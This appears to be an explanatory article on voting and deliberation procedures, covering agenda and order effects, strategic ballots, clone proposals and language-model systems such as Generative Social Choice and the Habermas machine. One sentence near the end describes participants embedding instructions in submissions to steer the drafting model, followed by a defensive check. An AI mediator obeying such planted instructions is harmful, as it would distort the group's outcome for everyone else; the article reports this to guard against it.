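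*Constructive discussion* adds the rule that once the group has accepted a position because of an argument, it can reuse that argument only for a position that ranks higher on it. The group can therefore use each argument only a limited number of times, so the discussion eventually ends. But the result depends on the order in which the group uses the arguments. If it exhausts the arguments about fuel economy and cost before turning to performance, it buys the sports car. If it leaves fuel economy until last, it buys the luxury sedan, and if it leaves cost until last, the minivan.

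Only *debate* always leads to the same result. In a debate, two people with exactly opposite preferences take turns choosing positions and arguments, each trying to reach their own favourite. If one ranks the cars sports car, minivan, sedan and the other ranks them in reverse, they end up with the minivan from any starting point. The result is the middle car when the top car from each argument's ranking is listed in the order of either person's preferences.

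In the model, two opponents reach a more stable conclusion than a group without opposing sides, because each can undo any advantage the other gains from the order. But the compromise is the middle one of the cars that come first on each argument, regardless of how many people support each car. If the group also considered acceleration and looks, and the sports car came first on both, the debate would end with the sports car. So anyone who decides which considerations count as separate arguments can still influence the outcome. Chung and Duggan also take the set of positions as given, so the participants can't invent a fourth car.

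In sequential deliberation, later pairs gradually reduce the influence of the starting point, and after nine rounds almost none is left. When a committee treats its earlier decisions as binding, its starting point can keep influencing the outcome.

### Decisions that constrain later ones

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies groups that vote on connected questions one at a time and stand by their earlier decisions. In its example, a government of three considers whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. Everyone agrees that the government can afford two of the increases without higher taxes, but not all three.

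| | Education | Health care | Defence | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority positions conflict with one another. If the government votes on taxes first, it unanimously rejects an increase. It then approves more money for education and health care, and has to reject more money for defence despite a majority in favour. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three spending increases and must raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

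The members have the same ideals as the three voters in the example with three projects, except that funding everything now requires a tax rise. The total number of disagreements between members and the result, counted question by question, is 4 if taxes come first and 6 if they come last. Even with taxes first, the order of the other votes matters, because the government drops whichever spending increase comes up last, and the member who opposed that increase gets everything they wanted.

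Members can take advantage of this by misreporting their views as well as by changing the order. Suppose taxes come first and defence last, and member 3 cares most about defence. If member 3 votes against health care, health care fails two to one, and the government can still afford defence when it comes up. List proves that if every order would lead to the same decisions, no single member can gain by misreporting, provided the group uses majority voting or another rule under which extra support never hurts a proposition. A group therefore has reason to worry about order effects even if it always follows the same agenda.

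Taking questions in different orders can lead a group to contradictory decisions exactly when its votes on each question, taken separately, would be inconsistent with one another. List shows that a group can always prevent these order effects only by giving up at least one of three requirements for combining votes: treating all members equally, allowing every consistent set of individual views, and settling every question.

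A group could let one member decide everything, but few groups would accept that. It could also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions undecided. With m separate questions, contradictions are impossible if each decision needs more than (m − 1)/m of the votes. The government has five questions, including whether the three spending increases together require a tax rise, so each decision would need more than 80 per cent of the votes, which means all three members. They would agree not to raise taxes but decide nothing about education, health care or defence.

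The most attractive solution depends on the members' opinions. Suppose they can line up from left to right so that, on every question, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and since that person's views are consistent, the group's are too. For example, one minister might want all three spending increases and a tax rise to pay for them, another only education and health care, and the third only education. They would adopt the second minister's plan whatever order they voted in.

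## Guarding against false reports and tactical proposals

Ordinary participants have less power than an agenda setter. They control only their own ballots, what they say when they bargain and the proposals they submit, but they can use each of these tactically.

### False ballots

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of a voter who gains by voting dishonestly. Three voters choose between *a*, *b* and *c*. The option with the most first choices wins, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. The first voter will vote for *a* and the second for *b*. The third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter votes honestly for *c*, all three options tie and *a*, that voter's last choice, wins. Voting for *b* instead makes *b* win.

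Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance has this weakness, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in 1975. Suppose there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule always picks a single winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that at least one of the following must then be true:

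- one particular voter always gets their first choice;
- some option can never win, whatever the ballots;
- in some situation, a voter can gain by misreporting.

Most groups would reject both of the first two, so they have to live with the third. Lotteries avoid the problem only in narrow cases. Gibbard showed in 1977 that the only lotteries immune to false ballots are mixtures of two kinds of rule, those where at most one voter's ballot counts and those where at most two options can win. Random dictatorship mixes rules of the first kind, and a majority vote between two randomly drawn options mixes rules of the second.

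Tactical voting does more harm than producing an occasional unfair result. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a popular option can lose just because everybody expects it to, and the vote count then doesn't reflect how popular it was. Voters who know a lot about how others plan to vote also gain an advantage over those who don't.

Some rules make a useful false ballot hard to find. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, finding one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection to a committee choosing among five options, because a member can try all 120 possible rankings.

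### Why the median resists exaggeration

Suppose the residents' association sets its annual fee at the average of its members' requests. Three honest requests for $40 and two for $100 give a fee of $64. A member who wants $100 can get it by asking for $280. If the association uses the median request instead, the fee is $40, and neither member who wants $100 can change it by asking for a different amount. More generally, someone who wants more than the median can move it only by asking for less than the median, which lowers it.

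In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Moulin identified all the rules with this protection, assuming that preferences are single-peaked and that people report only their ideal points. A rule that treats everyone alike, is efficient and never rewards a false report must choose the median of the members' ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. The five residents could therefore include up to four fixed ballots. With four at $0, the lowest request always wins. With two at $0 and two at the highest possible fee, the result is the ordinary median. The association can thus build in a preference for low fees without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) adds that these rules also resist groups of voters who coordinate their reports.

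The protection can fail if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose one resident wants a $100 fee but considers a small budget a waste, so she would rather pay nothing than anything up to $40. She knows that three of the other four members will ask for $0, $0 and $40. If she asks for $100, the fee will be somewhere between $0 and $40, depending on the last member. If she falsely asks for $0, the fee will be $0 whatever the last member requests, which is never worse for her and sometimes better.

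She needed to know three other ballots to be sure of this. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, proves that under the median rule with an odd number n of voters, a voter must know at least (n + 1)/2 other ballots to misreport without risk. This is the highest threshold possible for a rule that uses only first choices, treats voters alike, elects a unanimous favourite and never drops the winner because another voter switches to it.

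Requiring unanimity for change gives much less protection. If a group keeps its current policy unless everyone votes for the same alternative, knowing one ballot can be enough to give a member a reason to vote tactically. A member who wants policy p and hears that a colleague will vote for q knows that p can't pass. If she prefers q to the current policy, she loses nothing by voting for q. Requiring a large majority has a similar effect when a group votes on each project separately. With nine members, the threshold is five known ballots if a project needs five votes, but only three if it needs seven. Discussion before a vote can reveal how members plan to vote.

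### Honesty in sequential deliberation

Fain and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium of sequential deliberation on median graphs, meaning nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. In the version they analyse, the two people each report an ideal point to a platform instead of talking. The platform then computes the median of three points: the two reports and the disagreement alternative.

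The proof works backward from the last round. On a list of yes-or-no projects, the result for each project is the majority among one person's answer, the partner's answer and the current plan. The first person's answer matters only when the partner's answer differs from the current plan. In that case it decides the result, so a false answer produces the result that person didn't want.

Suppose the person lies about a project in an earlier round. If a later pair agrees on that project, their agreement decides it and the lie has no effect. Otherwise, the result from the earlier round stands, and the lie can only have moved it away from what the person wanted. This is true whichever pairs the organiser draws later, even if the same person takes part again, so no combination of lies can bring the outcome closer to the person's ideal point. Like the bound of 1.207, this result extends from project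 lists to every median graph.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes voters can rank the options in any order. On a median graph, a person's ideal point determines their whole ranking. A student who wants the dining hall remodelled only if the gym plan falls through doesn't fit this assumption and might gain by lying.

Dishonest reporting can also be an equilibrium. If both members of every pair repeat the current plan, one person who reports something else changes nothing, because the partner's report and the current plan still form a majority. The group could therefore stay with a starting plan that nobody likes. But these people would be no worse off reporting honestly, so there is no strong reason to expect such behaviour.

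Collusion is more tempting. In the earlier example with five voters and three projects, three voters each want just one project, a different one for each, and the other two want all three. If everyone answers honestly, each project has three supporters and a 9/13 long-run chance of going ahead. If the three single-project voters agree to reject everything, that chance falls to 4/13. Each one's expected distance from the outcome drops from 1.69 to 1.31, while the expected social cost rises from 6.9 to 8.1. But the pact is unstable, because each of them would do even better by secretly asking for their own project.

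Outside median graphs, even one person can gain from a false report. Suppose two council members are changing the budgets for parks and roads, and each prefers whichever plan is closer in a straight line to their ideal. The first wants no change. The second wants $10 million more for parks. The disagreement alternative adds $5 million for parks and $12 million for roads. If both are honest, the Nash formula gives parks an extra $5 million and leaves roads unchanged. If the first claims to want a $10 million cut to parks, the increase falls to about $3.1 million.

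Real bargainers can also threaten to walk away, which the platform doesn't allow. In the first round of the earlier five-project example, the pair wanted 10100 and 00001, and the disagreement alternative was 01100. The median of these three is 00100. But the first person could refuse to drop the second project unless the partner accepts the first one. If the partner agreed, the outcome would be 10100, which is the first person's ideal and exactly as far from the partner's ideal as the disagreement alternative.

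### Hiding how much one cares

People can also gain under the Nash formula by misstating the strength of their preferences. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and will get nothing if they disagree. The first values every dollar equally. For the second, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so $y is worth √y. If x is the first person's share, the product of their gains is x√(100 − x), which is highest when the first person gets about $67 and the second about $33. If the second person claims to value every dollar equally too, each gets $50.

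Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this incentive in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. As Kıbrıs (2002) reports in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each person does best to claim that extra money loses value as slowly as the other will believe, whatever the other claims. With one good to divide, both do this and split it equally. The result may be fair, but the claims reveal nothing about how much the money matters to either person.

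When people bargain over several goods, they can also lie about which ones they prefer. Kıbrıs examines bargaining over how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. If everyone prefers having some of both the public good and their own money to lacking either one, certain equilibria are efficient despite the lies. Each person then pays in proportion to how much they value a little more of the public good. Without that condition on preferences, the outcome can be inefficient.

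Sequential deliberation protects against false reports by settling each project separately by majority. Limiting people to yes-or-no answers isn't enough by itself. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) shows that when a group distributes items among its members, Nash bargaining can reward lies even if each person values every item at either 0 or 1.

### Near-copies of a proposal

A participant may gain by adding a proposal even when casting a false ballot wouldn't help. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot, so A wins by 3 to 2. If a supporter of B then submits B2, a slightly worse version that everyone ranks just below B, B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

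| Ballots | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters: A, B, B2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 voters: B, B2, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Near-copies have the opposite effect when only first choices count. If five voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, A wins. If two of A's supporters switch to a near-copy of A, B wins with four votes to A's three and the near-copy's two.

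In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for this weakness. Options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins. Instant-runoff voting passes this test, and so does Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, apart from complications with ties. Ranked pairs accepts the results of two-way contests in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

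Plurality Veto also passes if the voters take their turns in the same order. A group of clones starts with the same total points as a single option would have had. Because every voter ranks the clones together, each veto counts against the group exactly when it would have counted against the single option. Copeland's rule fails because each clone of B gives another win to any option that beats B, which can decide the result when majorities form a cycle.

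B and B2 count as clones only if no voter ranks A between them. If even one voter does, the guarantee no longer applies, so an organiser should still merge obvious duplicates before the vote, especially if participants can use language models to write dozens of variations.

### Withdrawing a proposal and adding a rival

Participants can also gain by removing options. In the earlier example with nine flying club members, four ranked the small-plane fleet first, three the large-plane fleet and two the mixed fleet. If the club counts only first choices, the small-plane fleet wins. The two members who want a mixed fleet prefer large planes to small ones, so they do better if they withdraw their proposal and vote for the large-plane fleet, which then wins by five to four. Their withdrawal removes the mixed fleet, which is the Condorcet winner.

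Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton called this *strategic candidacy*. They proved in 2001 that, with at least three possible candidates, any rule that always elects a unanimous favourite and doesn't let one voter decide everything will sometimes allow a losing candidate to change the winner by entering or leaving. An organiser can limit the problem by electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, since removing a losing option doesn't affect the other two-way contests. In the flying club example, the mixed fleet would then win, and its supporters would have no reason to withdraw it.

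In participatory budgeting, projects also compete for money. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 2. Suppose a bench costs 1 and has three votes, a playground costs 2 and has two votes, and a bicycle rack costs 1 and has one vote. The city considers projects in order of votes and skips any it can't afford, so it funds the bench and the rack. If the bench's proposer withdraws it, the playground takes the whole budget. The rack's proposer therefore gains if somebody submits a cheap, popular bench.

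Faliszewski and colleagues tested how often removing projects matters in 543 real elections, keeping everyone's votes on the remaining projects unchanged. Under the rule in the example, the most common one, more than 47 per cent of the 10,531 losing projects would have won if one, two or three particular other projects had been removed. For most of these, removing a single project was enough. With up to three removals, 43 per cent of losing projects would have won under Phragmén and 40 per cent under Equal Shares, two rules designed to divide the money more proportionally among groups of voters.

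Finding the smallest such set of projects is NP-hard under Phragmén and Equal Shares, even if all projects cost the same. Faliszewski and colleagues still checked every set of up to three projects, which took 38,000 hours of processor time for Phragmén. They use the results to measure how close a project came to winning, and do not suggest that anyone tampered with these elections. They also note that coordination can be harmless, as when environmental activists agree on which projects to submit.

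### Signs and safeguards

None of the signs below proves dishonesty. People may change their answers because a discussion persuaded them, and two similar proposals may come from people who have never met.

| Problem | Possible sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False ballots | Votes differ sharply from an earlier anonymous survey of the same people | Use the median to choose a single number; otherwise hide running totals |
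| Collusion | Several people suddenly give identical answers that don't match their earlier views | Keep reports private and announce each pair at the last moment |
| Everyone repeats the current plan | Sequences with different starting plans end where they began | Collect ideal points before showing anyone the current plan |
| Exaggeration or threats in a bargain | People take more extreme positions once they see the disagreement alternative | Collect ideal points first; on a median graph, let a platform compute the result |
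| Near-copies | The winner changes when the organiser recounts without one of two similar options | Merge duplicates and use a rule that is independent of clones |
| Strategic withdrawal | A proposal disappears after a poll, and its supporters' second choice wins | Close the list before any polling and elect the Condorcet winner if there is one |
| Adding or removing budget projects | A project wins or loses only because one other project is on the list | Set one deadline for submissions and withdrawals, and keep some money for projects that narrowly lose |

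## Using language models to write the options

Several of these tactics work only because participants write the proposals themselves. A group can instead have a language model write them, based on what participants say they want. The model could also write proposals that no participant would submit. None of the 100 committee members with their separate clauses had a reason to submit the plain text, but a model given all their versions could write it. The group then chooses between the model's drafts, either by having members vote or by predicting how they would vote.

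### Building a slate of statements

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, point out two limits of ordinary voting on open-ended questions. It can't select an option that nobody listed, and it can't show how people would rank an option written after they voted. They use a language model for both tasks, which they describe as two kinds of query:

- A *discriminative query* takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give the statement.
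- A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

The number r determines how broad the agreement has to be. In the committee, a query with r = 1 returns one member's own version, which suits that member perfectly. With r = 20, it returns the plain text, which is one clause away from what each member wants. If the text included anyone's clause, the twentieth most satisfied member would be at least two clauses away.

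Fish and colleagues use these queries to produce a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure is as follows:

1. A generative query finds the statement with the highest possible twentieth-highest rating.
2. Discriminative queries identify the 20 people who would rate this statement highest, and the organiser assigns it to them.
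3. Those 20 people leave the pool, and the procedure repeats with the rest until everyone has a statement.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that no 20 people could all rate another statement at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those the model didn't write.

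To see why, suppose there were 20 such people, who would all rate a missing statement at least 5 out of 6 but their assigned statements below 5. All 20 were still in the pool at the start of the first round in which any of them left, so that round's query must have found a statement whose twentieth-highest rating was at least 5. Everyone who left in that round therefore rated their assigned statement 5 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

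A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so one query may not cover everyone in a large group. If each generative query can cover at most an eighth of the participants, the guarantee requires at least about 194 million queries in the worst case for 1,200 people and five statements. The proof uses statements tailored to small sets of people, much like the example in which every group of three named its own plan. Fish and colleagues consider it implausible that so many tailored statements would exist. If opinions vary along only a few dimensions, each query can use a random sample of participants whose size doesn't have to grow with the population.

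### Testing the slate on opinions about abortion

In August 2024, for an updated version of the paper, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion at length and to rate five sample statements from 0 to 6. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each person's answers and four of their ratings, and had it predict the fifth. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

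GPT-4o was worse at identifying which people could agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used a separate method to cluster people with similar views and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

They showed the resulting slate of five statements to a new sample of 100 residents, along with a second slate of five that GPT-4o had written in a single step from the same answers. For each slate, they matched 20 people to each statement in the way that maximized the average rating.

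| | Slate from the procedure | Slate written in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement, out of 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People it captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People it captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who would all have rated the same statement from the other slate higher than any of them rated the statement they were matched with. It would take 20 such people to violate the guarantee. Both slates did well, partly because people were matched with statements after rating them. The more elaborate procedure's advantage is small for a sample of this size.

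A group that needs one policy still has to choose among the statements in a slate. Three of the five statements clearly favoured legal abortion, one opposed it, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine out of ten people share an opinion, statements expressing it should take up nine-tenths of the words. Giving each side a statement of equal length would mislead readers. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's answers become less accurate. Their system outperformed four simpler methods on four sets of texts from drug reviews and an online consultation. These tests used predicted ratings instead of the writers' own, so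 they provide weaker evidence than the abortion survey.

### The Habermas machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas machine looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Participants, mostly in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never talked to each other directly.

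1. Each member spends five minutes writing down their opinion in private.
2. A language model writes 16 drafts of a group statement from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the winner.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winning statements, which the members rank themselves. The same voting rule selects one.
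5. Members write criticisms of the chosen statement. The system uses these to produce four revised statements, and the members vote again.

Members therefore see only 4 of the 64 drafts in each stage. The rest drop out on the strength of predictions.

Both elections use the Schulze rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories and measures each chain by its narrowest victory. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that is independent of clones because a model may write many drafts that say nearly the same thing.

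An earlier system from the same laboratory instead added up predicted strengths of preference, which are hard to compare between people, and adding them up rewards exaggeration. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the predicted election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the results. So the quality of the statements depended heavily on how the system selected them, as well as on how well the model wrote.

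| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas machine against human mediators | 439 | Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time |
| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692 | Members preferred the revision 64 to 68 per cent of the time |
| Revisions with and without access to the criticisms | 245 | Groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher |
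| Members read each other's opinions, with no group statement | 372 | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Online assembly representative of the UK population | 200 | Agreement within groups rose, as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and group members had no chance to criticise the mediators' statements. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

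Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a position. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average after groups used the machine, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that working through a mediator matters more than whether the mediator is a person or a machine.

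The online assembly met for three one-hour sessions and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts.

To see whether the group statements reflected minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numerical vectors and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because members who disliked the first version used their criticisms to change it.

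### Replication and criticism

The main result held in the online assembly, which used a representative sample, but the same researchers ran it. No independent team appears to have published a replication with human participants since then. Some evidence suggests that the fair treatment of minorities may not extend to large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several models on summaries of 1,000 opinions about tariffs and about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one than at representing everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries vary with the order in which the model receives the opinions, so a drafting model can bring back the path dependence that a single vote on a fixed list avoids.

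Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that large groups might get short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a statement reflected a thousand opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the result at every level. This remains a proposal, and it wouldn't save participants any work. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

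Other critics question the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the ideas about democracy that the designers built into the machine. Tessler and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it fairly describes where everyone stands. That defence works for a statement of opinion but is less convincing for a plan that somebody will carry out.

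Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, would not let such systems make binding decisions. In their view, a group has no single will that a procedure could uncover, and each system's design affects its results. They would instead use the results to help people think about their own and others' views. Some people may also refuse to take part. In a study of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, although the study did not show them any AI-written statements.

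### When a majority can override everyone else

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Schulze rule because the weight of 0.36 for minorities is an average over many groups, and nothing in the rule protects the minority in any particular group.

Suppose five people rank four statements. Three rank W first, two rank it last, and all five rank C second. The Schulze rule elects W, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. W may be a reasonable decision, but it is hard to call it common ground when two of the five people rank it last.

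Chooi and colleagues propose choosing from the *proportional veto core* instead, a concept that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives each group of voters the power to block a share of the options that matches the group's size. A group can block a statement if

share of voters in the group + share of statements that they all prefer to it > 1.

The two people who dislike W are 40 per cent of the voters, and they prefer the other three statements, which make up 75 per cent of the list. The two shares add up to 115 per cent, which is more than 100, so these two voters can block W. The three who prefer W to C can't block C, because 60 per cent of the voters plus 25 per cent of the statements is only 85 per cent. The core consists of all the statements that no group can block.

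A model can write endlessly many statements, so Chooi and colleagues define a set's share of the statements as the probability that the model writes one from that set. If it would do so 30 per cent of the time, the set's share is 30 per cent. They also replace the 1 in the formula with 1 + ε, where ε is a small allowance. Without it there may be no acceptable statement, for instance if each statement has a slightly better version that everyone prefers. The smallest allowance that puts a statement in the core is its *critical ε*. Lower values are better, and the critical ε is 0.15 for W and 0 for C.

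### Striking out the least liked draft

Their algorithm for finding an acceptable statement is short:

1. The model writes a batch of drafts.
2. The organiser draws a voter at random, who strikes out the remaining draft they like least.
3. She repeats step 2, drawing from all voters each time, until one draft is left.

The procedure resembles Plurality Veto, but every draft starts out equal, so a compromise that everybody ranks second can win.

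With 20 drafts there are 19 turns. Suppose a group of like-minded voters gets eight of them. The winning draft was available at every turn, so each of these voters struck out a draft they liked less than the winner. The whole group can therefore prefer at most 11 of the 20 drafts to the winner, or 55 per cent, because the eight struck drafts and the winner itself are excluded. The group had 8/19 of the turns, or 42 per cent. These two percentages add up to less than 100, so the group can't block the winner. The same calculation works for a group of any size.

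This shows only that the winner is acceptable to the voters drawn, judged against the drafts in the batch. For the result to hold for the whole population and everything the model might write, both samples must be large. With ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula that Chooi and colleagues prove gives a batch of about 10,800 drafts. This number doesn't depend on how many voters there are, but nobody could pick their least favourite of 10,800 texts. An organiser would have to use predicted preferences or accept a smaller batch without the full guarantee. With 20 drafts, voters can find their least favourite by comparing two at a time, with an average of ten comparisons per turn.

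### Why recognising a good draft takes longer than writing one

It takes a much larger batch of drafts to identify an acceptable statement than to include one. Suppose each voter in turn strikes out what they like least, and together they remove a share 1 − ε of everything the model might write. By the same reasoning as before, no group can block what is left, given the allowance ε. Each new draft is therefore acceptable with probability at least ε. With ε = 0.05, the chance that a batch of 60 drafts contains no acceptable statement is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The number of drafts needed to include an acceptable statement grows in proportion to 1/ε.

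Identifying the acceptable draft can be harder than generating it, even when there are only two statements. Suppose half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, and the model writes A 56 per cent of the time and B 44 per cent. With an allowance of 0.05, A's supporters can block B, because 50 and 56 per cent add up to more than 105 per cent. B's supporters can't block A, so only A is acceptable. A handful of drafts will almost certainly include both statements, but to find out which one is acceptable, the organiser has to estimate how often the model writes each.

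In a batch of m drafts, the observed share of A typically differs from the true share by about 1/(2√m), so the number of drafts she needs to detect a difference of about ε grows as 1/ε². If she halves the allowance, she needs about twice as many drafts to have an acceptable one in the batch, but four times as many to know which one it is. The number of voters she has to ask grows the same way, because she may also have to tell a small majority for A from a small majority for B. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm could do substantially better in the worst case.

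### A comparison with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a statement on six political topics, including abortion and policing. The voters were 100 fictional people. OpenAI's model gpt-5-mini wrote 100 statements per topic in their roles, then ranked all the statements from each voter's point of view. Each method had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the critical ε measured how acceptable its choice was to all 100 voters. The table gives averages over the six topics, and its last column shows a second test in which every voter was conservative.

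| Method | Critical ε, mixed voters | Critical ε, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Borda count | 0.0026 | |
| Schulze rule | 0.0047 | |
| Model writes a statement from the 20 statements and the rankings | 0.0054 | 0.049 |
| Model writes a statement from descriptions of the voters | 0.0056 | 0.022 |
| Model writes a statement knowing only the topic | 0.010 | 0.073 |
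| Instant-runoff voting | 0.013 | |
| Model writes a statement from the 20 statements alone | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Random statement | 0.018 | 0.075 |
| Most first choices | 0.034 | |

In this version of the veto rule, all voters strike out statements simultaneously. It was expected to do well, because it is designed to choose from the core and the critical ε measures distance from the core. The more interesting result is that counting first choices did worse than picking a statement at random. The voting rules finished in the same order on preference data from real elections.

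Chooi and colleagues conclude that the model's own statements do better than many standard voting rules. On average, the statements did better than counting first choices, but the Schulze rule did slightly better than even the best-informed model, though the model did better than Schulze on abortion.

When all the voters were conservative, the model wrote much worse statements, although it did better when given descriptions of them. On abortion, a statement written from the topic alone had a critical ε of 0.28. Chooi and colleagues had expected the decline because developers train models to suit the general population. The veto rule did as well as before because it relied on what the voters disliked rather than on the model to find a compromise.

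### How the choice of drafts affects the outcome

In the example with A and B, the voters are evenly divided, and A is the only acceptable statement because the model writes it more often. If an organiser changed the instructions so that the model wrote B 56 per cent of the time, B would become the only acceptable statement, even though no voter's opinion had changed. Whoever sets up the model therefore has some of the power of an agenda setter.

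The veto rule's dependence on how many similar drafts the model writes can protect minorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule is independent of clones, so if voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the 99 count as one and the insult wins. Under the veto rule, even a small minority can veto the insult. But if the model wrote 99 insulting drafts and one neutral draft, a minority of 10 per cent could veto only about ten of the insulting ones.

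Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the organiser must choose a source of drafts that voters broadly accept. In their experiments, a model wrote each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter. If a model could do this perfectly, each draft would be the chosen voter's ideal statement. With a large sample, the winner's social cost would then be at most about twice the lowest possible, by the earlier argument about Plurality Veto. This limit would no longer hold if the model understood some voters better than others.

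The Habermas machine has no special mechanism to make its drafts represent the range of opinions in the group. It may also be less accurate at predicting how people who write in non-standard English would rank the drafts, and members can't vote to bring back a draft it eliminated based on its predictions. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

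Participants can also try to influence the model directly by including instructions in their submissions that steer it towards a particular view, as Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that would work whatever the cause of a bad slate. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate. The group would adopt the slate only if the votes on participants' statements revealed no bloc that was large enough to deserve a statement but unrepresented by the slate.
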